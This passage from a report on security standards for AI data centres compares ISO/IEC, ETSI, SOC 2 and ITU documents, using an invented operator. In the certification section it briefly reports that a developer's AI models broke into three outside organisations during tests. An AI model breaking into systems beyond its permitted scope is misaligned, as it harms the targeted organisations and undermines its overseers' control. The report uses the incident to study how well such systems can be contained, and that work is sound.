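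The example scale for probability has a similar difficulty. An event expected once in 25 to 100 years counts as low, and one expected in 10 years as high. Flood records can support such estimates, but the frequency of attacks by a state depends on what the state wants and what the building contains, and both can change within a month. The draft tells operators to consider political risks of location, including war and terrorism. An operator in the Gulf that had followed this advice would have listed the danger before the 2026 drone strikes, but would still have had to guess its probability.

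### The European series and the American alternative

The European standards came first. CENELEC published its part on security systems, EN 50600-2-5, in 2016, and ISO and IEC published their version as a technical specification in 2018. CENELEC's *EN 50600-2-5* (2021) added a clause on intrusion, and the international text added the same clause in 2024. SC 39 says it is still working to align its documents with the European ones. Much of the difference between the two texts is in the standards they cite. The European text relies on European standards for sprinklers, smoke detectors and burglar alarms, while the international one mostly cites IEC standards, which are easier for a builder in Brazil or Japan to use.

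National bodies may adopt or ignore an ISO or IEC standard. CENELEC's members, from 34 countries, must publish each finished European standard as a national one without changes and withdraw any conflicting national standard. This duty binds the national bodies but not data centre companies. Consultation on the revised Part 1 of the European series closed in April 2026, and CENELEC has scheduled publication for June 2027.

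Many operators and builders in the United States use TIA-942, a standard from the Telecommunications Industry Association. It covers a data centre's cabling, power, cooling, structure, fire protection and physical security, and rates sites from 1 to 4. A Rated-1 site has basic infrastructure, and a Rated-4 site should keep running through any single fault. The European series has four similar Availability Classes, ranging from a single supply path to fault tolerance. Both systems mainly rate a site's ability to stay in operation, so "Rated-4" does not mean the highest security.

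The association also plans DCE 9000, a quality-management standard for the data centre industry. Better quality control could reduce the number of defective power units, but a well-built site may still be vulnerable to theft.

### What an ISO/IEC 27001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, people and routines an organisation uses to find and deal with its security risks. It applies to any organisation. The organisation states what the system covers, decides how it will judge risks and which ones it will accept, and chooses its controls. It then compares these with the 93 controls in the standard's annex, 14 of which are physical, and writes a statement listing which of the 93 it applies and explaining why it leaves out the others.

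The auditor first reads these documents, then visits, interviews staff and checks samples of records. If the policy requires managers to review access rights every quarter, the auditor may ask for the last four reviews. The auditor also looks for internal audits, reviews by senior management and evidence that the organisation corrected earlier faults. According to *ISO/IEC 27001 Certification*, a promotional supplement produced with BSI, the British standards body, accredited certificates last three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The supplement describes an African telecommunications company that used its certificate to win new business and simplify audits by customers. Tarnholt hopes for the same benefits. BSI sells these audits, so it has an interest in publicising successful cases.

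A certificate's usefulness to a particular customer depends on its scope. Suppose Tarnholt certifies only its head office and its customer billing system. It can truthfully call itself certified to ISO/IEC 27001 even though no auditor has entered the accelerator hall. IBM publishes a list of its certified cloud services and refers customers to each service's own documents for its certification status. Checking those documents is more work for customers than looking for a logo on a home page, but it shows them whether the service they use is certified.

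A certificate doesn't show which attackers a site can resist, because the standard doesn't specify an attacker to defend against or require a test of strength. One operator's risk assessment may consider nothing more capable than ransomware gangs, while another's includes a foreign intelligence service with agents among the staff. Both can pass and receive similar certificates, because the auditor checks that each organisation has a sensible method, follows it and manages the risks it found. This flexibility has helped the standard to spread, since a bakery and a bank could not use the same list of security measures, but it makes certificates a poor way to compare two AI data centres.

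ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, uses the same structure for AI. An organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems sets a policy, assesses risks, considers how its systems may affect people and society, and keeps records of data and changes over a system's life. An auditor might ask who approved a model's release and whether that person had seen the impact assessment. The standard mostly leaves guards, cooling and server firmware to other standards. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2025).

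### Who holds the certificates

*ISO Survey 2024* (2025), the certification company GlobalSTD's summary of ISO's annual count, lists 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. ISO 9001, the general quality standard, has about 15 times as many certificates. The totals don't identify most of the sites, so readers can't tell how many are data centres and how many are offices. Growth since the previous survey is also hard to judge because the 2023 results lacked Chinese certificates, as Kline points out in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*.

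Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025*, published in autumn 2026, is the newest survey and the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. It counted more than 3.28 million certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards surveyed. Global ACI is the international association of the bodies that accredit certifiers, and the survey includes only certificates from certifiers accredited under Global ACI's arrangement. The survey covers only management system standards, and ISO/IEC 22237 is not one, so it doesn't show how many buildings follow that standard.

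The AI developer Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* calls it the first and lists IBM's Granite models, the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore as later recipients. However, AWS had announced a certificate for four of its AI services two months earlier. Anthropic's certificate predates the July 2025 requirements for auditors, and was more than a year old when the company's models broke into three outside organisations during tests. The break-ins show that such a certificate is weak evidence that a laboratory can contain its own systems, though they don't prove the auditors were wrong, since an organisation can have sound procedures and still set up a test badly.

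American customers often ask for a SOC 2 report instead. An accountancy firm examines a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The report describes the tests and any failures, so it gives a customer more information than a one-page certificate. But the company writes its own description of the system, and usually shares the report only under a confidentiality agreement.

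The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes lists of controls for cloud services and, since 2025, for AI. Companies can enter their own questionnaire answers in its public register or pay for an outside assessment, so a listing may mean only that the company has filled in the questionnaire.

| What an operator may advertise | Who has checked it | What a buyer still needs to ask |
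|---|---|---|
| "Certified to ISO/IEC 27001" | A certification body, ideally an accredited one | Does the scope include this hall and its management network? |
| "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" | The same kind of body | Which AI systems and activities are included? |
| "SOC 2 Type 2" | An accountancy firm | Which system, which criteria, which period and what failures? |
| "Listed by the Cloud Security Alliance" | Possibly only the operator | Did an outside assessor take part? |
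| "Designed to EN 50600" | Possibly nobody | Has anyone inspected the finished building, and which class has each room? |

ISO does not certify organisations, so the phrase "ISO certified" is too vague to be useful. When a developer trains models in a rented building, its certificate may cover only its own staff and software, while the landlord's may cover only the areas outside the server hall. Someone has to compare the scopes of the two certificates to find out whether either covers the equipment inside the hall.

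BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* (2024) notes that commercial contracts and the laws of many countries refer to ISO/IEC 27001. Companies therefore have legal and commercial reasons to get certified that are unrelated to the threat to model weights.

### The February 2026 gap analysis

The Foundation for American Innovation compared security standards with AI training. To keep the comparison manageable, it assumed a data centre with one owner and one user, built to train frontier models (the most capable of their time), and did not specify whose chips the data centre contained. It then looked for where the standards' assumptions about network design, points of control and visibility no longer hold. The standards included ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, the Cloud Security Alliance's lists and four NIST publications: the Cybersecurity Framework, the AI Risk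 Management Framework and two catalogues of security requirements for government systems and their contractors.

The internal network has no inspection points, and adding them would be hard. Thousands of accelerators exchange results at every step of training, often writing directly into each other's memory, and all of them wait for the slowest. An inspection device that delays a small part of this traffic can therefore hold up the whole run. The operator could watch for unusual volumes or destinations, but can't easily read the data passing between the chips.

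The foundation recommends treating the whole management system of controllers, firmware updates and scheduling software as the most privileged part of the site, with its own isolated network and tightly restricted access. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as equally privileged, with strong checks that nobody has altered the checkpoints. An operator can do all of this under ISO/IEC 27001. A good risk assessment would identify the checkpoint store as a critical asset, and an auditor would then expect to see controls on it. However, the standard does not mention checkpoints, so if the operator overlooks them, the auditor may too.

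The foundation also found that, outside classified facilities, data centre standards rarely recommend adequate protection against emanations, the stray signals that TEMPEST rules cover. This omission is reasonable for an ordinary data centre, whose likely attackers have easier methods. It matters more when an operator has to plan for foreign intelligence services, though shielding a hall of this size would be expensive and the published summary does not estimate how often such attacks would succeed.

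Responding to an intrusion is also more expensive. Suppose Tarnholt suspects that someone has broken into a cluster of 20,000 accelerators, which it rents out at $2.50 an hour each. Stopping the cluster for a day to investigate costs $1.2 million in lost rent. If the alarm is false, the manager who ordered the stop will have to explain the loss, so there will be pressure to let the run continue. The foundation recommends writing separate response plans for stolen weights, poisoned checkpoints and tampered training data, and allowing for long recovery times. With a plan agreed beforehand, the manager would at least not have to make the decision alone.

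The study compares documents with a typical design, so it doesn't show how well any real laboratory protects its cluster. It also covers only the case of one owner and one user, which excludes companies like Tarnholt, where customers share a site and may attack each other. The foundation acknowledges that shared sites, and sites that run finished models for the public, would add problems. It would keep the existing standards, and proposes starting from NIST's strictest general set of controls and adding an overlay, a document that adapts those controls to AI training. NIST has since taken a similar approach.

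### No security project for AI sites at SC 39

SC 39 would be a natural committee to write an international standard on the physical security of AI data centres, since it wrote the one for ordinary data centres. Its September 2025 business plan contains no such project. The plan discusses AI at length and includes a forecast that data centre capacity will grow by a third every year until 2030, with 70 per cent of it supporting advanced AI. It treats this growth as a problem of electricity, water, cooling and carbon. Its projects on buildings cover cabling, management information, environmental maturity, resilience and liquid cooling.

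SC 39 has one project with AI in its title, a technical report on AI and the sustainable provisioning of data centres. ISO/IEC lists it as a newly registered project (stage 20.00) with a first draft from the working group. The subcommittee also has a joint group with SC 42, the AI subcommittee, but that group is looking at "Green AI" and energy-efficient models.

Any participating country could propose a security project, and SC 39's ballot rules would not make it unusually difficult. The business plan mentions a shortage of experts, especially in new areas such as AI, and warns that the technology may change faster than the committee can write standards. The warning is justified, because the clause on intrusion took three years to get from the European standard into the international one, although the text already existed. ISO normally allows about three years for a new standard, so a proposal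 accepted in early 2027 would produce one in 2030 if nothing went wrong.

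## The European specification for AI computing platforms

In May 2026 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a specification for much of the equipment that ISO/IEC 22237 leaves out. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) covers the servers, accelerators and software that run AI models in data centres and at smaller sites close to users. Unlike ISO/IEC 27001, it mentions model theft and interrupted training runs, and specifies features for designers to build. However, it recommends rather than requires several of the most useful features, so a platform can conform without them.

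### How ETSI decides

ETSI is one of the EU's three recognised standards organisations, alongside CEN and CENELEC. Companies join it directly, whereas at ISO they work through a national body. ETSI has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026). *ETSI approach to technology research and some initial thoughts on 6G* (Boswarthick, 2024) reports that research organisations and universities make up over 15 per cent of members. Anyone can download the finished documents free of charge, but taking part in the drafting is harder. Under ETSI's *Chair's Guide*, a guest may attend a committee for three meetings or six months, whichever is shorter, but can't vote or submit texts for decision.

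Committees try to reach consensus. If they can't, members vote, and a proposal needs 71 per cent of the weighted votes. A company's weight rises with its turnover in the field, so a large chip maker's vote counts for more than a start-up's. In 2022 the European Commission complained that this gave some multinationals too much power. The EU then changed the law so that representatives of national standards bodies take the main decisions on any standard the Commission requests.

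ETSI publishes several kinds of document, and three of them matter here.

| Document | Who approves it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Group report (GR) | The industry group that wrote it | Informs and recommends |
| Technical specification (TS) | The technical committee responsible | Sets requirements |
| European Standard (EN) | National standards bodies, after a public enquiry | Sets requirements, and obliges national bodies to publish it and withdraw conflicting standards |

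### From a 2023 report to a 2026 specification

The specification grew out of ETSI's group report GR SAI 009, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023). According to its cover, the report represents the views of participating members, not necessarily those of all ETSI members. It lists 16 threats to the platform, from fire to altered firmware, and 21 to the models, data and training scripts on it. For example, a thief might copy a running model from memory or recover one from an improperly wiped disk.

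A permanent technical committee took over the industry group's work and first met in December 2023. In *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)* (2024), the committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, lists the platform specification among the projects it inherited. The drafters added requirements for large language models in March 2024 and changed the title and scope that August. The next draft in the document's change history dates from November 2025. Publication came almost two and a half years after the committee's first meeting.

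Neither document names the organisations that proposed or drafted it. BT, Huawei, Telefónica and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) were among the founders of the industry group in 2019, but they didn't necessarily back this specification. At least four members must support a new ETSI project, but ETSI keeps their names in a separate record, so readers of the specification can't easily tell whose interests shaped its requirements.

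In ETSI documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Group reports contain only recommendations, so the 2023 report advised designers to forbid remote logins to "root", the account with unlimited powers, whereas the specification prohibits such logins.

The specification is weaker than the report on system hardening. The report recommended fixing known high-risk vulnerabilities and separating the management network from the network that carries customers' data, but the specification drops this section. Rules taken from another ETSI standard cover some of the same measures, such as software updates, but not the separate management network, which was one of the main measures the Foundation for American Innovation recommended for AI training sites.

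### Requirements and recommendations

| Subject | What the platform "shall" do | What it "should" do |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Disable factory test ports, ban remote root logins, and admit only people and systems with verified permission | |
| Start-up | Use secure boot | |
| Models and data | Protect data entering and leaving, keep models and datasets confidential in storage, and back up system settings | Check that nobody has altered a model before running it |
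| Audit | Log events that involve AI assets and restrict access to the logs | Make recorded entries impossible to modify |
| Response | | Detect unusual traffic, intrusions and anomalies in the operating system |
| Resilience | | Monitor the health of accelerators and provide a safe mode for recovery |

In secure boot, each piece of start-up code checks the next before running it, beginning with code the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware. If an attacker replaces the operating system with an altered copy, the machine should fail to start.

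The specification's provisions on response and resilience are all recommendations, so a platform with no intrusion detection can conform. ETSI suggests using the baseboard management controller for the safe mode, since it still works when the main system has failed. Doing so makes these controllers a more attractive target for intruders, which strengthens the case for putting them on a separate network.

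### Sharing chips and saving training runs

If Tarnholt divides one accelerator between two customers, the specification requires the platform to give each customer its own computing capacity and memory, prevent the other from using them, and stop either from exceeding its quota. ETSI recommends doing this in hardware, by reserving part of the chip for each customer, but accepts separation by software. It also recommends making it difficult for one customer to infer that another exists. This is hard on a shared chip because one customer's job can slow down the other's.

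The platform must also be able to resume an interrupted training run. Suppose Tarnholt's cluster of 20,000 accelerators earns $50,000 an hour and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. A crash just before the next save wastes about $25,000 of work, and a 20-minute restart costs about $17,000 more. Engineers call the acceptable limits on these two losses the recovery point objective and the recovery time objective. The specification requires recovery to the moment when the fault occurred but sets no figure for either objective.

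That is the right target for a power failure but not always for an attack. If somebody began altering the model at noon and the platform detected the change at three o'clock, restoring the three o'clock version would preserve the damage. Tarnholt would need an older checkpoint that it trusts and a way to identify it.

ETSI recommends, but does not require, a service for detecting inference attacks, in which an attacker queries a finished model. Its 2023 report suggests running a second model beside the first to examine incoming queries. The second model might spot an input made to fool the first, or a series of queries meant to copy it. The detector shouldn't need access to the inner workings of the model it protects, because a platform has to host many kinds of model. An attacker who spreads queries across hundreds of accounts would be harder to catch, since each account might look normal.

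The model bill of materials, also only recommended, records a model's training and test data, any earlier model it was built on, its structure, and properties such as accuracy. The platform adds a cryptographic proof that nobody has changed the record, but this can't prove that the developer told the truth. ETSI warns that a detailed record could help attackers plan, and suggests splitting it into a public part and a restricted part. The proof also has no agreed format, and ETSI expects that this will need more research before such records can be widely used.

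### One model's route through the platform

A developer wants Tarnholt to run its model but doesn't want Tarnholt's administrators to copy it. Ordinary encryption protects the file on the way to the data centre and on disk, but the weights have to be decrypted in memory before the processor can use them. An administrator with root access can normally inspect that memory.

Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The hardware sets aside a protected environment, often called an enclave, that even the operating system's administrators can't read. For AI, the server's main processor and the accelerator each need an enclave, with a protected connection between them.

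The developer encrypts the model with its own key and sends it over an authenticated connection. Tarnholt stores the encrypted file, so a thief who takes the disk can't read the model. An administrator then asks the platform's management software for a protected environment, and the software checks that the administrator has permission and that enough capacity is free.

The main processor measures its own environment and sets it up. Measuring means calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone changes the software. Trusted platform modules, security chips that ETSI gives as an example, build up a single value as the machine starts. If *r* is the value so far and *c* is the next component, the new value is

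*r*′ = H(*r* ‖ H(*c*)),

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values together. An altered component, or the right components in the wrong order, gives a different final result.

The accelerator then measures its own environment and sends the result to the main processor, which verifies it. This check is called attestation. If the customer's policy requires it, the two also set up a new key to encrypt their connection. The 2023 report describes how the management software can pass the model's key to the enclave of one chosen accelerator, so that no other chip can decrypt the model file.

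In ETSI's example, the main processor checks the accelerator and then signals to the platform's management software that everything is ready, without involving the developer. If the developer distrusts Tarnholt, it needs to receive the hardware-signed measurements directly and compare them with the values it expects before it releases the key. ETSI mentions this kind of remote attestation as one option.

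While the model runs, the developer's software sends the platform's log service records such as who loaded the model or changed its parameters. ETSI recommends protecting these records with a Merkle tree. The service hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To check that an entry belongs to a log of 1,048,576 entries, an auditor needs only 20 other hashes. Tarnholt could still rewrite the whole log and calculate a new final hash undetected, unless somebody outside holds the old one.

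TS 104 033 requires "secure and isolated environments" for processing, but designers don't have to create them with confidential computing, which appears in an annex that contains no requirements. Conformance to the specification therefore doesn't guarantee that the root administrator can't read a developer's model weights.

### Outside the server

The specification is for platform designers. It doesn't cover wall thickness, the number of guards or how to protect the power plant. The 2023 report excluded physical destruction, as well as complete takeover by physical means or by deceiving staff. The specification keeps the report's list of threats unchanged. Unlike RAND's scale, it doesn't define which attackers a platform should resist.

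These omissions are reasonable for a document about computers, but they also weaken the protection inside the server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company published TEE.fail, an attack using a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between the processor and its memory. They extracted keys from Intel and AMD processors and could forge attestation results. The attacker has to open the server, so requiring two people to be present whenever a server is opened also helps protect attestation.

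ETSI recommends protecting the connection between the main processor and its accelerators, but makes no such recommendation for the links that carry results between accelerators during training. It also requires designers to protect data that travels to and from the "platform", which can mean either a server or a whole cluster. If Tarnholt's supplier calls the cluster the platform, that requirement does not cover traffic between the cluster's servers.

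### How a British code became a European Standard

The same committee produced EN 304 223, a standard for securing AI models and systems. Much of its text came from the British government. In November 2023 the NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development with its American counterpart. Agencies from 17 countries besides the UK endorsed them, though none from China or India. In February 2024 Cadzow announced a plan to turn these principles into an ETSI standard that would sit above ETSI's other AI security work.

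The UK government consulted on a more detailed code that year and published it in January 2025 as the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The code is voluntary and sets out 13 principles, which include protecting the infrastructure, securing the supply chain and disposing of models properly. The government submitted it to ETSI, which published a version as TS 104 223 in April 2025. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025) also lists a guide to help organisations implement it.

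National standards bodies then approved the text as EN 304 223, which ETSI published at the end of 2025. BSI is one of these bodies, so the principles become a British Standard, as well as a national standard in countries that had no say in the original British code. Adoption does not oblige companies to follow the principles, but a French or Polish buyer can ask for a national standard instead of a British policy document.

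The code became a technical specification in about three months, while the platform specification took more than two years. The British government had written the code and consulted on it before the committee voted. Campaigners have accused companies of gaining influence over European AI standards by offering the first draft, and the British government had the same advantage. Its influence is easier to defend because it published its draft and invited comments, but other countries still started from British choices about what to include.

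The UK had used this route before. Its 2018 code for connected consumer products, such as cameras and baby monitors, became an ETSI specification in 2019 and the European standard EN 303 645 in 2020. Singapore based a labelling scheme for consumer devices on the standard, and the UK later made parts of the standard law.

### What the two mappings establish

TS 104 033 includes tables that relate it to both European Standards. The table for EN 303 645 applies rules for consumer devices to AI platforms, which makes sense for many of the rules, such as secure updates. It reproduces the older standard's checklist with the columns for support and details left blank for manufacturers to fill in, so it isn't evidence that any platform meets the rules.

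A shorter table in the main text is supposed to show where the platform specification covers the older standard's 14 headings, but it has entries for only three. Two refer to rules on storing data and communicating securely. The third, for the ban on universal default passwords, is "n/a", although the longer table makes the ban mandatory for devices that use passwords. The "n/a" may mean that the platform specification adds nothing to the ban, but a designer could conclude that the ban doesn't apply and ship every management controller with the same factory password.

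The mapping to EN 304 223 gives the platform the role of "system operator", though an operator's duties belong to an organisation. Some of the matches are sound, such as protected logs on the platform helping an operator to keep an audit trail. Others are much looser. EN 304 223 requires operators to tell users how the system will use their data, and to support them after a security incident. The mapping matches these duties to the whole platform specification, on the grounds that all of it applies to deployment, but an accelerator cannot contact users.

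For the end of a model's life, the mapping refers to the bill of materials, which can identify a model but doesn't provide a way to erase it. The specification adds no requirement for wiping models, although the 2023 report listed badly wiped disks as a threat. The mapping also has no entries for staff training or security testing. An operator that buys a conforming platform therefore still has much to do to meet EN 304 223.

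### Claiming conformity

The specification contains no test procedures or certification scheme. In his 2024 presentation, Cadzow listed a clear way to demonstrate that a product complies as one quality of a good requirement. The ban on remote root logins meets this criterion because an inspector can try to log in. The recommendation to use "advanced anomaly detection algorithms" does not, since almost any supplier could claim to have some. ETSI describes the internal connections between the platform's security components as not testable and treats them as advice.

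ETSI announced the specification in June 2026 and described it as a "clear security baseline" that supports compliance with regulation, including the EU AI Act, though the legal effect of a standard under the Act is a separate question. The specification includes ETSI's usual disclaimer that it may not be accurate, sufficient or in line with any law. In the announcement, ETSI named no product or data centre that conforms and no government that requires the specification in its purchasing. National bodies have no duty to adopt a technical specification.

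A developer that rents from Tarnholt can make the specification binding through its contract. A clause that only requires conformity would leave the specification's recommendations optional, so the developer would have to list those it wants to make mandatory, such as confidential computing with remote attestation, hardware isolation and unalterable logs, and arrange for someone to test them.

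## The International Telecommunication Union and Chinese-led proposals

While ETSI was finishing its specification, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, began work on a standard that would partly overlap with it. All three organisations that ITU lists as supporting the draft are Chinese. This could mean that China is steering the rules for AI data centres, or that Chinese institutions are doing work that others haven't offered to do.

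### Member states and study groups

ITU has 194 member states. More than 1,000 companies, universities, research institutes and civil society organisations also take part, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). A company can join ITU directly, propose a text and edit it, but governments make the final decision if the text is contested. At ISO, a company has to work through its national standards body, and at ETSI, its vote carries more weight the higher its turnover.

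ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, has ten study groups. Study Group 17 covers security, and Study Group 11 covers signalling, the messages that network equipment uses to set up and control connections. Each group divides its subject into numbered "Questions", and a small team for each Question drafts the standards, which ITU calls Recommendations. ITU's *Report on the implementation of the strategic plan* (2026) counts 272 new and revised Recommendations in 2025, down from 412 in 2024.

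Most Recommendations go through the alternative approval process, which is meant for technical texts with no policy or regulatory consequences. When a study group thinks a draft is ready, it gives its "consent", and members, including companies as well as governments, have four weeks to comment. If nobody makes a substantive comment, the text becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. If a dispute reaches a meeting, at least two governments must object to block approval.

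The traditional approval process is slower and gives governments more control. The study group first "determines" that a draft is mature. ITU then asks all member states whether the group may consider approving it at its next meeting, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. At the meeting, a single government can still block the text by objecting, which no country can do alone in an ISO ballot.

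ITU Recommendations are voluntary, even for the governments that approved them. ITU also administers treaties that bind governments, such as the Radio Regulations on the use of radio frequencies. A buyer who hears "UN standard" may therefore think a Recommendation has more force than it does.

### The draft on AI cloud platforms

In November 2025 the state-owned telephone company China Mobile, Beijing Jiaotong University and the government-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen proposed a new standard to Study Group 17, ITU's *Security Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Cloud Platform* (2025). The group's meeting opened on 3 December, and by 11 December the project was in the work programme under the provisional name X.sr-AIcp.

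The work programme's entry, ITU's *Security requirements for Artificial Intelligence cloud platform* (2025), names the same three supporters, listing the laboratory as "Pengcheng Labs". According to its summary, AI adds new components and threats at each layer of a cloud service that the security requirements for ordinary cloud platforms don't cover. The drafters plan to analyse the threats layer by layer and derive requirements from them.

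The summary lists four layers but no specific threats. The threats in this table illustrate what each layer might involve, using an invented company called Tarnholt.

| Layer | What Tarnholt would sell | A threat that AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure as a service | Accelerators, storage and network connections | The next customer reads a model left in an accelerator's memory |
| Platform as a service | Ready-made tools for training models | A malicious component enters through an open-source framework |
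| Model as a service | Access to a finished model that Tarnholt runs | A customer sends enough queries to build an imitation |
| Software as a service | An application built on a model, such as an office assistant | Hidden instructions in a document make the assistant leak data |

The first two layers overlap with ETSI's specification. The model layer could add more, because ETSI only recommends a service for detecting attacks on a model through its queries. The summary doesn't mention walls, guards or power plants, so an operator would still need something like ISO/IEC 22237 for the building.

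In January 2026 ITU listed the draft as "under study", with medium priority and a target date of September 2027. It will go through the traditional approval process, which takes at least two meetings. If the study group determines the text in September 2027, approval will come at a later meeting.

The entry also lists SC 27, the ISO and IEC subcommittee that wrote ISO/IEC 27001, as a body to keep informed, which gives it no veto. ITU has published joint texts with ISO and IEC before, including ISO/IEC 27017 on security controls for cloud services, which is also ITU Recommendation X.1631. A similar arrangement could bring the new draft to companies that don't consult ITU's catalogue, but neither side has announced one.

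### Four related documents

The study group registered a companion draft, X.sr-AIec (*Security requirements for AI-Enhanced collaboration in cloud computing infrastructure*), less than six minutes after the first. It deals with AI spread between data centres, smaller local sites and devices, for uses such as power grids. Its supporters are the government research institute CAICT, an automotive engineering institute and State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network. Its summary is much more specific than that of X.sr-AIcp, and the threats it lists include attackers copying models from devices they can physically reach and poisoning the updates that sites exchange while training a model together.

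Study Group 17 is also preparing a technical report on links between "computing power centres", a literal translation of the Chinese term for data centres built for heavy computation. ITU technical reports are informational and set no requirements. In November 2025, China Telecom, Harbin Institute of Technology and Peng Cheng Laboratory proposed text for one section of the report in ITU's *Propose to add contents in section 8 for XSTR.sec-int-cpc* (2025). China has a practical interest in the subject because, since 2022, it has been building data centres in its western provinces, where power is cheap, under a national programme to serve cities in the east. If an operator splits a training run between two such sites, parts of the model continuously travel between them, and security at the server halls can't protect those parts in transit.

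ITU's *Signalling requirements and architecture for AI data centre* (2025) is a draft Recommendation from Study Group 11's February 2025 meeting. Judging by its title, it covers how the network in an AI data centre should work, with security as a side issue at most.

The most advanced of these texts is X.2211, on security requirements for AI systems. Study Group 17 determined it at its June 2026 meeting (ITU, 2026), so it then still needed consultation with member states and approval at a later meeting. Its title suggests a general standard for AI systems, closer to ETSI's EN 304 223 than to a standard for data centres.

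| Document | Organisations named as supporters or contributors | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| X.sr-AIcp, AI cloud platforms | China Mobile, Beijing Jiaotong University, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Under study, January 2026; target September 2027 |
| X.sr-AIec, AI across cloud and devices | State Grid, CAICT, China Automotive Engineering Research Institute | Under study, January 2026; target March 2028 |
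| XSTR.sec-int-cpc, linked computing centres | China Telecom, Harbin Institute of Technology, Peng Cheng Laboratory | Report in drafting, November 2025 |
| Q.AIDCS-SRA, signalling in AI data centres | None; ITU gives only "Editor(s)" | Draft Recommendation, February 2025 |
| X.2211, security of AI systems | None; ITU gives only the study group | Determined, June 2026 |

### Steering the rules or filling a gap

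The eight organisations that ITU names in connection with three of these documents are all Chinese, and several belong to the state. As first drafters, they have the same advantage that the British government had at ETSI. So Chinese institutions are choosing the subjects and supplying much of the early text.

It is harder to show that they control the result. Under the traditional process, any member state, including the United States, can block X.sr-AIcp at the final meeting. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, but ITU did not take it forward after European governments and others objected. ITU's senior officials aren't Chinese either. Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026) reports that in November 2026 member states re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin,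 as secretary-general and a Japanese engineer, Seizo Onoe, as head of the standards bureau. But officials don't write the drafts, and governments can't object at the meeting unless they send someone.

A text's requirements are better evidence of bias than its proposers' nationality. Signs of bias would include a requirement that only one country's suppliers could meet, a compulsory technique on which a supporter holds the patent, or a duty to give the authorities access to customers' models. The published summaries contain nothing like this. The X.sr-AIec summary calls for isolation during training, signed models and anomaly detection, which are close to measures in ETSI's specification. But a summary could leave out a contentious clause, and most outside experts can't check because only registered users from ITU's membership can open the drafts.

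The other explanation also has support. When the three Chinese organisations made their proposal, SC 39, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for data centres, had no security project for AI sites. A few months later, the Foundation for American Innovation, which has no reason to favour Chinese proposals, concluded that existing security standards don't fit AI training. But European and American organisations were doing similar work elsewhere. ETSI had already been working on its platform specification for years, and NIST has since published a draft of its own. Chinese companies were not confined to ITU, since Huawei helped to found ETSI's group on AI security.

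So far, Chinese institutions have mostly proposed standards on subjects that ITU had not covered but other standards bodies had. This still gives them influence, because a government that takes its standards from ITU would start from their text. It is doubtful that American operators would accept even a sound standard drafted by a Chinese institution. Officials in Washington may distrust a text from China Mobile, much as delegates at ISO and IEC distrusted the NSA's ciphers.

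### Who uses ITU Recommendations

The *Financial Times* reported in 2019, in an article about Chinese proposals on facial recognition, that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly adopt ITU standards as policy. This may be because a regulator with few engineers and no seat on an ISO committee can download a finished Recommendation free of charge and copy it into a national rule. If that rule covers imported servers, the regulator can also defend it under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade as based on an international standard. Every state can join ITU, so the openness principle that counted against the dolphin agreement would be less of an obstacle to that defence.

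Few figures exist on how often this happens. In a December 2025 circular, ITU (2025) asked governments, companies and universities how countries use its Recommendations in conformity assessment, including type approval, the official permission to sell equipment. It received 17 responses from 15 countries, fewer than 8 per cent of its member states. Its database listed 15 testing laboratories in February 2026. ITU told its governing Council that the survey confirmed "strong interest" in its conformity programme, but 17 responses are too few to show much about worldwide practice. Countries that use Recommendations may not have answered, and the survey covered telecommunications equipment in general, not AI platforms.

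To support countries with little standards capacity, ITU reports that between 2022 and 2025 it awarded 713 fellowships to help delegates from eligible developing countries take part in its standards work, and held 62 meetings of regional groups. These numbers measure attendance. A closer example of influence on national rules is ITU's help to six East African countries in developing regulations on electronic waste while it was also writing standards on the subject. The report doesn't say how much of the standards went into the regulations, but ITU was well placed to connect them because it worked on both.

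American and European companies use some ITU Recommendations every day. The digital certificates that identify secure websites follow X.509, which Study Group 17 maintains. Companies adopted it because browsers and servers have to read the same certificates. That reason doesn't apply to a list of security requirements, since two data centres can exchange data even if only one of them encrypts its checkpoints. Large American cloud companies mainly advertise ISO/IEC certificates and SOC 2 reports, and there is little evidence that they or their European competitors follow ITU's cloud security Recommendations as a separate standard. X.sr-AIcp has no users yet because it has no approved text.

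### The Seoul summit and the shared database

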